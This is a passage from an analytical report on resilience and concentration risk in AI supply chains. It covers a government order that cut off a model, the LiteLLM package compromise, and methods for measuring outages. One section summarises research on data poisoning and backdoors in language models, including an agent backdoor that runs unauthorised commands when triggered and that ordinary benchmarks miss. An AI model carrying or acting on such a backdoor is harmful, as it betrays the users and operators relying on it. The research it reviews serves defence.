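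Buying the same model through several companies gave no protection. Customers could get Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, which would have helped if one cloud had failed. But The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A single letter led to the model's removal from every region, compared with the two out of 39 that the drones damaged.

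The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after almost 19 days, but customers of the three clouds waited longer. The restored model had a stricter safety filter, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A program that had worked with Fable 5 in June could therefore get some answers from a different model in July.

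The episode is a weak test of dependence because the models had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have rebuilt important services around them in that time, or dismissed the staff who previously did the work. Anthropic's older models also stayed online, so most customers didn't need a second provider. An order against every Anthropic model would have been much more disruptive, because rivals probably lack the spare capacity to serve all of Anthropic's customers.

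Separate companies can also be subject to the same government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so a hospital in Europe that uses one as a backup for another is still exposed to US export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that the same standard, applied to every leading provider, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was contesting the order and had reason to stress its consequences, but one government could still cut off both the hospital's main provider and its backup. A model that the hospital has already downloaded is safer in this respect, since its developer can't switch it off remotely.

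Physical attack or legal compulsion can take away a cloud service, and protection against one can increase exposure to the other. A data residency rule that keeps a bank's records in the UAE may stop the bank from moving them after a strike. If an American company runs the data centre, the bank may still depend on US government decisions. Stark and Wilkie treat physical attack and legal compulsion as separate threats to the same service, and recommend arrangements in which no single provider or jurisdiction can dictate what happens in a crisis.

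### What websites changed after the attack on Dyn

On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded Dyn, a company that provided DNS for many well-known websites, with traffic from cameras, home routers and other devices they had infected with malware called Mirai. Many people couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for parts of the day. The sites' own servers were working, but visitors' computers couldn't look up their addresses. According to US prosecutors, one participant had wanted to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. The attackers didn't need to know which sites depended on Dyn to cause widespread damage.

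Any of these sites could have reduced the risk by adding a second DNS provider. In *Have We Learned from the Mirai-Dyn Incident?* (2020), Kashaf and colleagues compared websites' dependence in 2016 and 2020 to see whether they had done so. Kumar and colleagues report that the share of popular sites critically dependent on an outside DNS provider grew by 4.7% after the attack, to the 84.8% mentioned earlier. By 2020, four of about 10,000 DNS providers were critical to half of the websites.

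This is a net change, so Dyn's former customers may have added a second provider while other sites stopped running their own DNS and moved to a single outside company. Still, websites as a whole did not become less dependent on hubs after a widely reported attack on one. If AI customers behave similarly, losing a region or a model may not lead many of them to pay for a backup.

### Whether better defences make up for a bigger target

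Websites may have had a good reason to rely on one large DNS provider, since a specialist with a worldwide network can absorb a flood of traffic that would overwhelm a company's own servers. Defenders of concentration can likewise argue that AI hubs are harder to attack than small suppliers because they have more guards, engineers and spare equipment. An attacker has to weigh that difficulty against the damage the attack would do.

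Suppose one supplier serves half of all customers in a market and ten others serve 5% each. Disabling a small supplier takes the attacker one unit of money and effort and does five percentage points of damage. If disabling the large one takes four units, it does 12.5 points of damage per unit and is the better target. At ten units the two are equally attractive, and at 25 units attacking the large supplier does only two points of damage per unit.

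Strong defences at the hub also limit what a poorly funded attacker can do. With five units to spend, an attacker can take down 55% of the market if disabling the hub costs four units, but only 25% if it costs 25 units. With ten units, however, the attacker can take down half the market by disabling all ten small suppliers and leaving the hub alone. If those suppliers all run the same software, disabling the first might cost one unit and each of the others a tenth of a unit, for a total of 1.9 units instead of ten.

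A fairer comparison between one supplier and ten keeps total defence spending the same. Suppose that each unit a supplier spends on defence halves an attacker's chance of success, and that the attacker tries once, against one supplier. A single supplier has all the customers and the whole budget, while ten equal suppliers each have a tenth of both.

| Total defence spending | Average loss with one supplier | Average loss with ten suppliers |
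|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 100% | 10% |
| 2 units | 25% | 8.7% |
| 5 units | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| 8 units | 0.4% | 5.7% |

Concentration becomes the better choice at about 3.7 units of spending, when an attack on the single supplier has less than an 8% chance of success. The worst case doesn't improve, since a successful attack still stops everyone. A single large supplier may also attract more attacks. At five units, its advantage disappears if it faces more than about 2.3 times as many attacks as the ten suppliers together.

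The result depends heavily on how well extra spending works. Suppose an attack on a supplier that spends $g$ units succeeds with probability $1/(1+g)$, so that each further unit helps less than the one before. With a total budget of $G$, the average loss is then $1/(1+G)$ for one supplier and $1/(10+G)$ for ten, so concentration is worse at every level of spending. The argument for large hubs therefore holds only if their extra spending keeps reducing the chance of a successful attack by a large proportion.

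A larger provider is plausibly better protected against floods of traffic, because a larger network can absorb a larger flood. Amazon depended mostly on the UAE's air defences to stop drones, and its best protection was having most of its regions far from the war. Technical security can't stop a government order, though a large provider may be better able to negotiate an end to the order.

An attacker can choose the easiest method, so a hub's strongest defence matters only if there is no easier way round it. Disabling the two UAE zones took somewhere between a couple of drones and the whole barrage, depending on how much of the barrage Iran needed to get those drones through. The order to Anthropic took the government little more than a letter. But few attackers have long-range drones, and only a government can impose export controls. For a criminal group that has neither option, a small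 supplier may well be the better target.

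## Compromise of a supplier that keeps running

A criminal group without drones or legal powers can still tamper with the software, data or models that a supplier passes on to its customers. The supplier keeps working, so failover never starts.

Removing a supplier can stop its customers within seconds, and they start looking for a workaround as soon as they notice. Tampering with a supplier may harm almost nobody in the first minute, but the harm keeps growing until someone discovers the tampering.

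### Exposure grows until someone notices

Suppose $N$ organisations use a piece of software, a share $a$ of them installs the newest version each hour, and $T$ hours pass before somebody discovers the tampering and withdraws the bad version. The number of organisations exposed is roughly

$$E = N a T.$$

If 10,000 organisations use the software and 5% of them update each hour, tampering that lasts two and a half hours exposes about 1,250 of them. The same multiplication for a full day gives 12,000, which exceeds the total because it counts some organisations more than once. The formula $N(1-e^{-aT})$ avoids this and gives about 7,000, where $N$ is the number of organisations, $a$ is the fraction that update each hour and $T$ is the number of hours.

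A change to a hosted model reaches every customer at once without anyone installing it, and the number of bad answers grows with time rather than with the number of installations. Suppose 2,000 hospitals each send 500 recordings a day to one provider to be turned into notes, and tampering corrupts one note in 10,000. That makes 100 corrupted notes a day. After a month, the hospitals would have to find 3,000 corrupted notes among 30 million. A one-day outage would affect a million notes, but the doctors would know about every one of them.

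Both calculations apply equally to an accidental fault that nobody notices. The difference is that an attacker can try to make $T$ longer.

### Two bad versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the gateway software mentioned earlier, is also a library that developers build into their own programs. It lets an application reach many model providers through one interface. Developers usually download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions that stole passwords and other credentials from the machines that ran them. The published accounts don't mention altered model answers, but the attack was still an integrity failure because it corrupted LiteLLM's code.

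LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases. Somebody had already compromised the scanner, which seems to have given the attackers the credentials to publish under LiteLLM's name. As in Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, the problem began in a security tool.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. FutureSearch, a company that runs AI research agents, published a count the next day in *LiteLLM Hack*, and PyPI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 2 April.

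| Account | Time available | Downloads of the bad versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since PyPI runs the index and had more time to check. In its timeline, the first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. According to the other two accounts, the bad versions had already been removed by then. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC that day, more than five hours after the upload, to check their systems.

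PyPI also provides the numbers for the exposure formula. People and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of those installations take whichever version is newest. Over 152 minutes, with the middle of that range, the formula gives

$$1{,}700 \times 0.45 \times 152 \approx 116{,}000.$$

This is close to the 119,000 that PyPI counted, but it isn't an independent test, because PyPI calculated the 40–50% from the same downloads. The formula is more useful for estimating how many downloads there would have been if nobody had noticed, which at the same rate is about 1.1 million in a full day.

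Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. An automated system that rebuilds a company's software can download the same package many times a day, while one download may end up on many machines. Also, one of the two versions took effect on installation, but the other harmed only those who used LiteLLM's gateway component. Nobody has published a count of the organisations affected.

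According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a bug in the malicious code exposed the attack by crashing a machine at the company, which an engineer then investigated with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM without the engineer choosing to. PyPI received 13 reports from users. The crash made a hidden failure visible to a user, though researchers who scan new uploads might have found the malware anyway.

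The same wave of attacks hit telnyx, a much less widely used package, whose bad versions stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Two cases are far too few to establish that compromises of popular packages are generally caught sooner because more people are there to notice, but if so, a hub's larger $N$ would come with a shorter $T$.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

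PyPI removed the bad versions on 24 March, within a few hours, which limited how many organisations were exposed. But stolen credentials work until their owner replaces them, so the losses at each exposed organisation can keep growing for much longer. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) dates the intruder's access to some of its systems to 24–30 March, a period of up to six days.

The consequences looked serious at first. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. Nolan reported that an extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. When its investigation ended in June, Mercor (2026) wrote that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited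 subset" of its nearly five million experts, that the effect on customers was also very limited, and that all the leading AI developers had since increased their work with the company. Mercor has good reason to play down the damage, but its customers' return suggests they didn't find it disastrous.

The compromise spread from a security scanner to a library, and then to a company that handles data for leading AI developers. This resembles the simulated accidents in the car industry, except that the compromise spread through stolen credentials instead of missing parts, and each supplier kept operating.

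### A router as a shared dependency

Companies use tools like LiteLLM partly so that no single model provider can stop their service. To switch between providers, the tool needs credentials for all of them. A compromised copy can therefore expose a company's accounts with every provider it uses. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai article, makes this point and reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

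LiteLLM is clearly a hub, measured by the number of packages that depend on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list it as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted one of the bad versions, while the rest specified an older version or ruled out newer ones. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, as well as companies' private programs.

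A bank that adds a second provider through a router becomes less exposed to outages at either provider, but has more to lose if someone compromises the router. This can still be worthwhile, since model providers have outages every month and attacks like this one are much rarer. The bank could reduce the risk by giving the router credentials that work only for sending requests to models and have low spending limits.

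LiteLLM also shows that hidden accidents can last longer than hidden attacks. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes an ordinary upgrade on 4 June. The new version removed the labels that FutureSearch attached to each request to charge the right customer. Requests still succeeded and the model providers still charged FutureSearch, but FutureSearch charged its customers almost nothing for nearly six and a half days. In the last 24 hours before discovering the fault, it served 74,636 requests at a cost of about $1,508.

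LiteLLM had described the change in its release notes, and the software logged a warning each time it removed a label. FutureSearch had alerts for spending that rose too fast but none for spending that fell to zero. An engineer noticed the fault only because a cost chart for an experiment came up empty. The fault lasted about 60 times as long as the malicious versions had stayed on PyPI. It affected only customers who relied on those labels, but nobody was looking for it the way researchers look for malware.

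### Tampering with what a model learns from

An attacker can also try to corrupt a model before anyone uses it by planting text in its training data. Researchers call this data poisoning, and much of their work on it concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase or other cue appears, then does what the attacker wants.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed number of planted documents can remain effective as developers train larger models on more data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger when their training data contained 250 poisoned documents, but none did when it contained 100. For the largest models,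 the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The result seems to be different for damage not aimed at a particular behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupted. The loss of quality rose as a power of the share of bad data, though the exact relationship changed with model size and training time. If a developer doubles its clean data, the same amount of accidental rubbish should therefore do less harm, but the same 250 planted documents may work as well as before. This would make even a single model robust to accidents but fragile to attack.

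Planted text first has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that about 0.13% of crawled web pages could carry an outsider's text into a training set. Few pages accept text from outsiders, and developers' quality filters discard most of those that do. Still, 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open training set.

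The planted behaviour also has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Several later studies did, with mixed results:

- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted text in 0.1% of the training data so that an AI agent would run an unauthorised command in response to a trigger. After clean later training, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test requests in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 93% in the largest (4 billion). With another kind of trigger, these figures were only 2% and 10.5%.
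- Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival. Later training removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million.
- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) looked at a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. A further stage on clean examples of preferred answers switched it off.
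- In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), retraining cut a backdoor's success rate from 56% to 6% in one model, but another model's rate went from 84% to 86%.

The first two results suggest opposite effects of model size, but both could be right because they involve different behaviours. A slight preference between two companies may fade under later training more easily than a fixed response to a specific cue. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. There is good evidence that the number of documents needed stays constant for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it remains uncertain how dangerous the method is for a finished commercial model.

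Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. Specialized audits do better, though not reliably. The method in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) detected only 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, even when users specified which task to check. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

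A second provider may not help against planted text if the developers of both models collected training data from the same web pages. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one large open training set and all of them in two others. But commercial developers filter and supplement such data differently, so planted text could affect one model and not another.

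An attacker who gains access to a finished model doesn't need the training data. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, suffered a security breach in July 2026. If a hospital has downloaded a bad copy of a model, the developer can't correct it remotely the way a provider can correct a hosted model.

### A compromised vendor in a simulated banking system

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how trouble at one AI vendor could spread through the banking system. Its artificial network has 60 vendors and 220 banks. The average bank uses 11.3 vendors, and half the vendors serve 32 banks or fewer, but the largest serves 194. Another 1,400 links represent money that banks owe one another.

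Each simulated day, a compromised vendor has an 18% chance of recovering and a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor that serves one of the same banks. It may also impair the banks it serves, especially those that rely on it heavily. Badly impaired banks pass losses on to other banks, and a bank defaults when the losses it receives exceed about 94% of its capital.

| What fails first | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
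|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical vendors | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One vendor of middling importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One minor vendor | 12 | None |
| Ten minor vendors chosen at random | About 27 | Almost none |
| Two of the most critical vendors | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One of the most critical, with repairs twice as slow | 152 | $2,342 billion |

One well-chosen vendor therefore impairs nearly five times as many banks as ten random minor ones. The comparison exaggerates the gap between attacks and accidents because Leytes draws the ten only from the minor vendors, whereas real accidents also happen at large ones. Ten vendors drawn at random from all 60 would include at least one of the five most critical about 61% of the time.

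The result also depends heavily on how easily vendors infect one another. A typical vendor shares banks with 41 others and stays infected for about five and a half days. With a 10% daily chance of infecting each, it would infect nearly 23 of them if all were still healthy. When one of the most critical vendors fails first, 43 of the 60 vendors are infected at the peak. Much of the damage may therefore come from this assumed spread rather than from the first vendor's own customers. Some spread is realistic, since credentials stolen through LiteLLM helped attackers move from one company to another. But Leytes acknowledges that real spread depends on shared code and login systems as well as shared customers.

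The model contains no observations of real banks or vendors, and Leytes writes that no number in it "should be read as a forecast for a real institution". It also treats an outage, a corrupted model and stolen data alike, as an impairment at the bank, so it can't show whether hidden tampering does more harm than a visible failure. The closest it comes is the last row of the table, which doubles the repair time, because a compromise that takes longer to find also takes longer to repair. This raises the average loss by 45%, but the number of impaired banks by only 19%.

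### Defences and the suppliers behind them

A digital signature shows that a release came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. After the attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of its software. PyPI recommends a related method, trusted publishing, in which it accepts releases from a specific automated process that uses short-lived credentials. FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. That is plausible for the attack as it happened, because LiteLLM's early evidence suggests that the attackers bypassed its normal release process and uploaded directly to PyPI.

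A signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the process that produces the release. PyPI warns that attackers target these automated processes, and LiteLLM's process included the compromised scanner. A developer could also unknowingly sign a poisoned model. The method relies on some of the same large suppliers as everything else. Trusted publishing works with four platforms, including one from Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub also hosts both LiteLLM's signed images and the key for checking them.

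PyPI suggests that users wait, for example, three days before installing a new release. In March, that delay would have kept them from installing either bad version. Users who had already locked their installation to an exact version were also safe, including those running LiteLLM's official Docker image. The delay doesn't depend on another supplier if the user's own software enforces it.

Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. FutureSearch discovered the malware because one of its machines had installed the new version immediately. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend on researchers who inspect new uploads, and anything they missed would reach all users at about the same time. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises users to exempt those from the delay. After the March attack, FutureSearch routinely stayed a release or two behind.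 This contributed to its billing fault in June, because a newer version without the fault had been available for three weeks.

A customer using a hosted model can delay a change only if the provider keeps the old version running, and must trust that the provider is actually doing so. Comparing answers from two providers is a more independent check, though there seems to be little published evidence of how well it detects tampering. Suppose a bank sends 100,000 requests a day to its main model and repeats 1% of them on a second one. If tampering affects one request in 10,000, the bank will check an affected request about once every ten days. If the two models disagree on 5% of ordinary requests, the bank will also see about 500 harmless disagreements over the same ten days.

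Comparing the two models' answers works better when the bank concentrates on important decisions, such as large payments, and when the right answer leaves little room for interpretation. It fails if both models learned from the same planted text, if one input can fool both, or if both answers pass through the same compromised router, which could alter them.

Independent monitoring means checking a supplier against a record that the supplier doesn't produce. FutureSearch's billing relied on LiteLLM's log of requests, so when LiteLLM dropped the labels, the charges disappeared too. The model providers' bills were a separate record, and comparing them daily with customers' payments would have revealed the fault within a day or so. FutureSearch has since added alerts for unusually low spending and for any completed task with no recorded cost.

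For AI agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run and giving agents only the permissions they need. These measures can limit the damage from poisoned data, a bad update or an honest mistake, because they restrict the agent's actions whatever the cause. A fixed rule that blocks payments above a certain amount doesn't depend on any AI supplier. If the bank instead uses a second model to judge each payment, the check also depends on that model's supplier. If the same company supplies the agent, one compromise could affect both.

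## Measurements that would test the claim

Backups, fixed rules and independent checks affect how many services stop when a supplier fails. A test of the claim therefore has to count working services, not companies or links.

### Three ways to remove suppliers

The test needs a dependency graph in which each service has a weight equal to its share of real use. The graph also has to record whether a service needs a particular supplier or could use another one instead. The analyst removes suppliers one at a time and, after each removal, adds up the weights of the services that still work. Three rules for choosing what to remove give three curves:

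- **Random removal** gives every supplier the same chance of going next.
- **Removal by failure rate** makes a supplier that fails four times as often four times as likely to go next.
- **Attacker's choice** takes, for each number of removals, the combination that stops the most use.

Removing suppliers at random repeats what the physicists did in 2000. Removing them according to their failure rates imitates accidents better, because some suppliers are more reliable than others. Comparing the resulting damage with the damage when an attacker chooses which suppliers to remove would test the claim.

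Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, reduced such a curve to one number. They deleted the node with the most links, recounted everyone's links, deleted the new leader, and continued until nothing was left. Their robustness index is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{Q=1}^{N} s(Q),$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $s(Q)$ is the share of nodes in the largest connected cluster after $Q$ deletions. This $R$ is the average height of the curve, so unlike the loss $R(k)$ defined earlier, a high value is good. It runs from about $1/N$ for a star, where one hub holds everything together, to about 0.5 for a network in which every node links to every other.

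The index $R$ measures damage that the breaking point doesn't reflect. Schneider and colleagues rearranged about 5% of the links in a map of the European power grid, without giving any node more links or increasing the total length of the lines. This raised $R$ by 45% but hardly changed the point at which the grid broke apart.

For an AI supply chain, the cluster should give way to the share of use that still works. If $W(k)$ is that share after the loss of $k$ out of $n$ suppliers, the index becomes

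$$R_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} W(k).$$

### The curves for ten nodes

A hypothetical example has four suppliers and six services. Models A and B run on the same cloud, and model C runs on its developer's own computers.

| Service | Share of use | Models it can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | A |
| 2 | 20% | A or B |
| 3 | 20% | B |
| 4 | 10% | B or C |
| 5 | 10% | C |
| 6 | 10% | A or C |

Losing the cloud also disables A and B, leaving 30% of use working. Losing A leaves 70%, losing B leaves 80% and losing C leaves 90%. The average of these four outcomes is 67.5%. If the cloud accounts for 10% of past failures, A for 40%, B for 30% and C for 20%, the average weighted by these rates is 73%. An attacker would disable the cloud and then C, leaving nothing working.

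| Suppliers removed | Random | By failure rate | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 73.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 38.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Index $R_W$ | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

With four suppliers, the index could reach 0.75 if every service could run on any one of them.

The original index would understate the cloud's importance. If the cloud is removed, the other nine nodes still form one connected cluster, because several services link to two models. By that measure the network has lost only the deleted node, although 70% of use has stopped. Counting links would also understate the cloud's importance, since it has two direct customers and each model has three.

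The result also depends on how often each component fails. If the cloud caused 70% of failures and each model 10%, an average accident would leave only 45% of usage working, and the curve for accidents would move much closer to the curve for attacks.

### What would confirm or refute the claim

The claim holds if removing nodes by failure rate leaves nearly all use working for the first few losses, while removing the nodes an attacker would choose cuts use steeply after one or two. It fails if ordinary accidents also do heavy damage, or if even the best-chosen attack does little. The ten-node example supports only the claim of fragility to attack, because the attack does severe damage but the average accident also stops 27% of use, which is too much to call the system robust.

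Analysts should set the thresholds before they see the data, because otherwise they could choose ones that make almost any result look like confirmation. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Analysts might require, for example, that an average supplier failure stops less than 5% of use and that the worst single removal stops more than 50%. The index can't settle the question alone, because it gives the tenth removal as much weight as the first.

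Removing suppliers one by one also assumes that they fail separately. A more realistic accident curve would replay recorded incidents in full, so that a fault like Google's in June 2025 would remove all of a company's regions together. Many failures are only partial. In *Structural robustness of the international food supply network under external shocks*, a study of trade in wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied both the share of countries hit by a shock and its severity. A test for AI could likewise remove a tenth of a cloud's capacity instead of the whole company. The analyst also has to record how long each loss lasts, which the curves leave out.

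### Tests that researchers have already run

The closest precedent is a software study, *Node package manager's dependency network robustness* (2021), which reports the effects of removing packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Whenever a package failed, every package that depended on it, directly or indirectly, failed too. Removing a single well-chosen package disabled 29.7% of the network, and removing 12 hubs disabled 60%. Removing 50 packages at random did almost nothing. Random removal did serious damage only on a far larger scale. Removing 78,233 packages, or 10% of the total, disabled 69% of the network.

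This is almost exactly the claimed pattern, and it appears after one removal. But the test treats every dependency as essential. Existing builds would also keep running if a package vanished, so the 29.7% measures what could no longer be installed or rebuilt.

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and Wang, 2025) maps 13,486 open-source components behind language models and 28,704 dependencies between them. More than 1,300 packages, about a tenth of the components, depend directly or indirectly on one library called transformers. That suggests a steep attack curve for shared software, but the number of dependent packages alone doesn't show how far the accident curve lies above it.

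Studies of websites have the same gap. *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018) estimates that failures at the ten largest providers of DNS, content delivery and certificate checks could affect 25–46% of the most popular sites. Without a matching figure for ten randomly chosen providers, the estimate shows how exposed sites are to large providers, but not whether targeted attacks would do more damage than accidents.

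No published study seems to have computed the three curves from the public data on the AI supply chain. Cen and colleagues present five analyses of their map, none of which involves removing a node. Their data can be downloaded, and a sensible first test would use established provisions and the relationships labelled as one-sided dependencies, leaving out investments and partnerships.

The result would still be hard to interpret, because the data don't show which suppliers can replace each other. An analyst could calculate lower and upper bounds by running the test twice, first treating all of a service's suppliers as essential and then treating them as interchangeable. In the ten-node example, an average random removal leaves 42.5% of use working if services 2, 4 and 6 need both their models, and 67.5% if either will do. If the bounds are that far apart on the real map, the test can't settle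 the question until someone measures which suppliers can replace each other.

### The missing inputs

| Input | Where it could come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic shares | Gateway logs and providers' billing records | Heavy use isn't the same as important use |
| Substitutability | Real tasks run on the backup model | Results change with each new model |
| Shared sites and software | Contracts, component lists and incident reports | Suppliers have suppliers of their own |
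| Spare capacity | Load tests and records of reserved chips | It changes by the hour |
| Joint outages | Status pages and automated test requests | Large overlaps are rare |

Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure what share of AI agents rely on the same model providers, clouds, data sources and tool interfaces. They say "currently nobody is systematically tracking" these metrics. Their own figure, that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers, must therefore be rough. They suggest that insurers work with model providers to track each policyholder's model use. Policyholders would have to report what the provider can't see, such as whether a request supports a payment system or something trivial.

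*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring substitutability by comparing the model in use with the best-scoring model from another provider on the skill the task requires. The gap is in Elo points, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and a backup two points behind would count as a much better substitute than one ten points behind. But if the ratings follow the chess scale, even the backup ten points behind would win about 49% of comparisons. A small gap also doesn't show that the backup can follow the same instructions or produce output that the rest of the software accepts. Running last month's real requests through both models would test substitutability more directly.

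Finding shared sites requires asking about backups as well as live systems. In a 2021 fire at a data centre of the French company OVHcloud, some customers lost their backups because these were in the building that burned (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026, *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*).

Spare capacity can change the curves as much as substitutability does. Suppose services 2 and 6 in the example normally use A, and service 4 normally uses B. If A fails, 70% of use keeps working only if B can take on 67% more than its normal load and C can take on twice its normal load. If neither has spare capacity and both reject the excess, 40% keeps working.

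*ContinuityBench* (2026) shows how a backup can fail this way. In its test, the main provider failed and 100 requests went to the backup at once. If the backup's limit were, say, 15 requests a minute, even evenly spaced requests would take nearly seven minutes to get through. But the software retried them all at the same fixed interval, which locked it out of the backup completely. Randomizing the delays between retries, the usual remedy for a retry storm, fixed the problem.

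### Estimating joint outages from status pages

Status pages record when incidents start and end, so an analyst can mark each provider as up or down in every five-minute interval. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of intervals in which providers A and B are down, and $p_{AB}$ the share in which both are. Independent failures would make $p_{AB}$ equal to $p_Ap_B$. The correlation used in the earlier failover formula is then

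$$\rho = \frac{p_{AB}-p_Ap_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

Some of that correlation may come from the working week. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time over 90 days. Independent outages would overlap for about 13 minutes in total. But if all the outages fall in the busiest quarter of the week, each provider is down for 4% of those hours, and the expected overlap rises to 52 minutes without any shared supplier. To adjust for this, the analyst calculates the chance overlap separately for each of the 168 hours of the week:

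$$p_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{168}\sum_{h=1}^{168} p_A(h)\,p_B(h).$$

An observed overlap of three hours would be 14 times the simple estimate but only 3.5 times the adjusted one. Like adjusting for question difficulty in the studies of shared mistakes, this adjustment helps identify the cause of the overlap but doesn't reduce the harm it does.

The analyst can check whether the remaining excess could be luck by shifting one provider's record by every possible number of whole weeks and measuring the overlap each time. This keeps each outage's length and time of week but breaks any link between the two companies' outages. If the true alignment of a year's record has more overlap than any of the other 51, chance would produce such a result about 2% of the time. Providers' reliability can change a lot within a year, so shifts of a few weeks make the fairest comparison.

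A short record won't be enough. If provider A has $n_A$ incidents with an average length of $d_A$ during a period $T$, and B has $n_B$ with an average length of $d_B$, the expected number of chance overlaps is roughly

$$\frac{n_A\,n_B\,(d_A+d_B)}{T}.$$

For the incidents that IsDown counted at Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2026, the formula gives about three overlaps. Six or more would occur by chance about one month in ten, so twice the expected number in a single month would prove little. Over two years at the same rates, the formula gives about 75 overlaps, and 150 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

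*AIDA* (2026) describes a longer archive of AI outages, with 2,977 incidents confirmed from official status records and archived pages. After merging overlapping reports, its main analysis covers 404 episodes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Four cloud incidents from late April 2026 had no confirmed end time, so the analysis treated them as ongoing. Because it compares AI outages only with periods free of cloud trouble, it had no usable comparison for any later episode. A study of joint outages should keep the periods of cloud trouble, since the effects of a shared supplier are most likely to appear then.

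Companies also differ in what they choose to announce. An independent monitor could avoid this problem by sending every provider the same simple request once a minute from several networks. If it also checked the answers, it would catch some integrity failures. If two providers fail together far more often than expected, as Claude and Grok may have done in September 2026, researchers could ask them whether they share sites.

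### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

Researchers can measure how much work stops when AI becomes unavailable by comparing what people accomplish with and without it. Even a perfect map of suppliers wouldn't show this. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, which made them a natural comparison group.

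| Study | People and period | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 developers, days around the ban | Software releases fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 developers, four working days before and after | No overall change for experienced developers, and more output from novices |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 developers, about four months | Productivity fell by 6.4%, with novices losing most |

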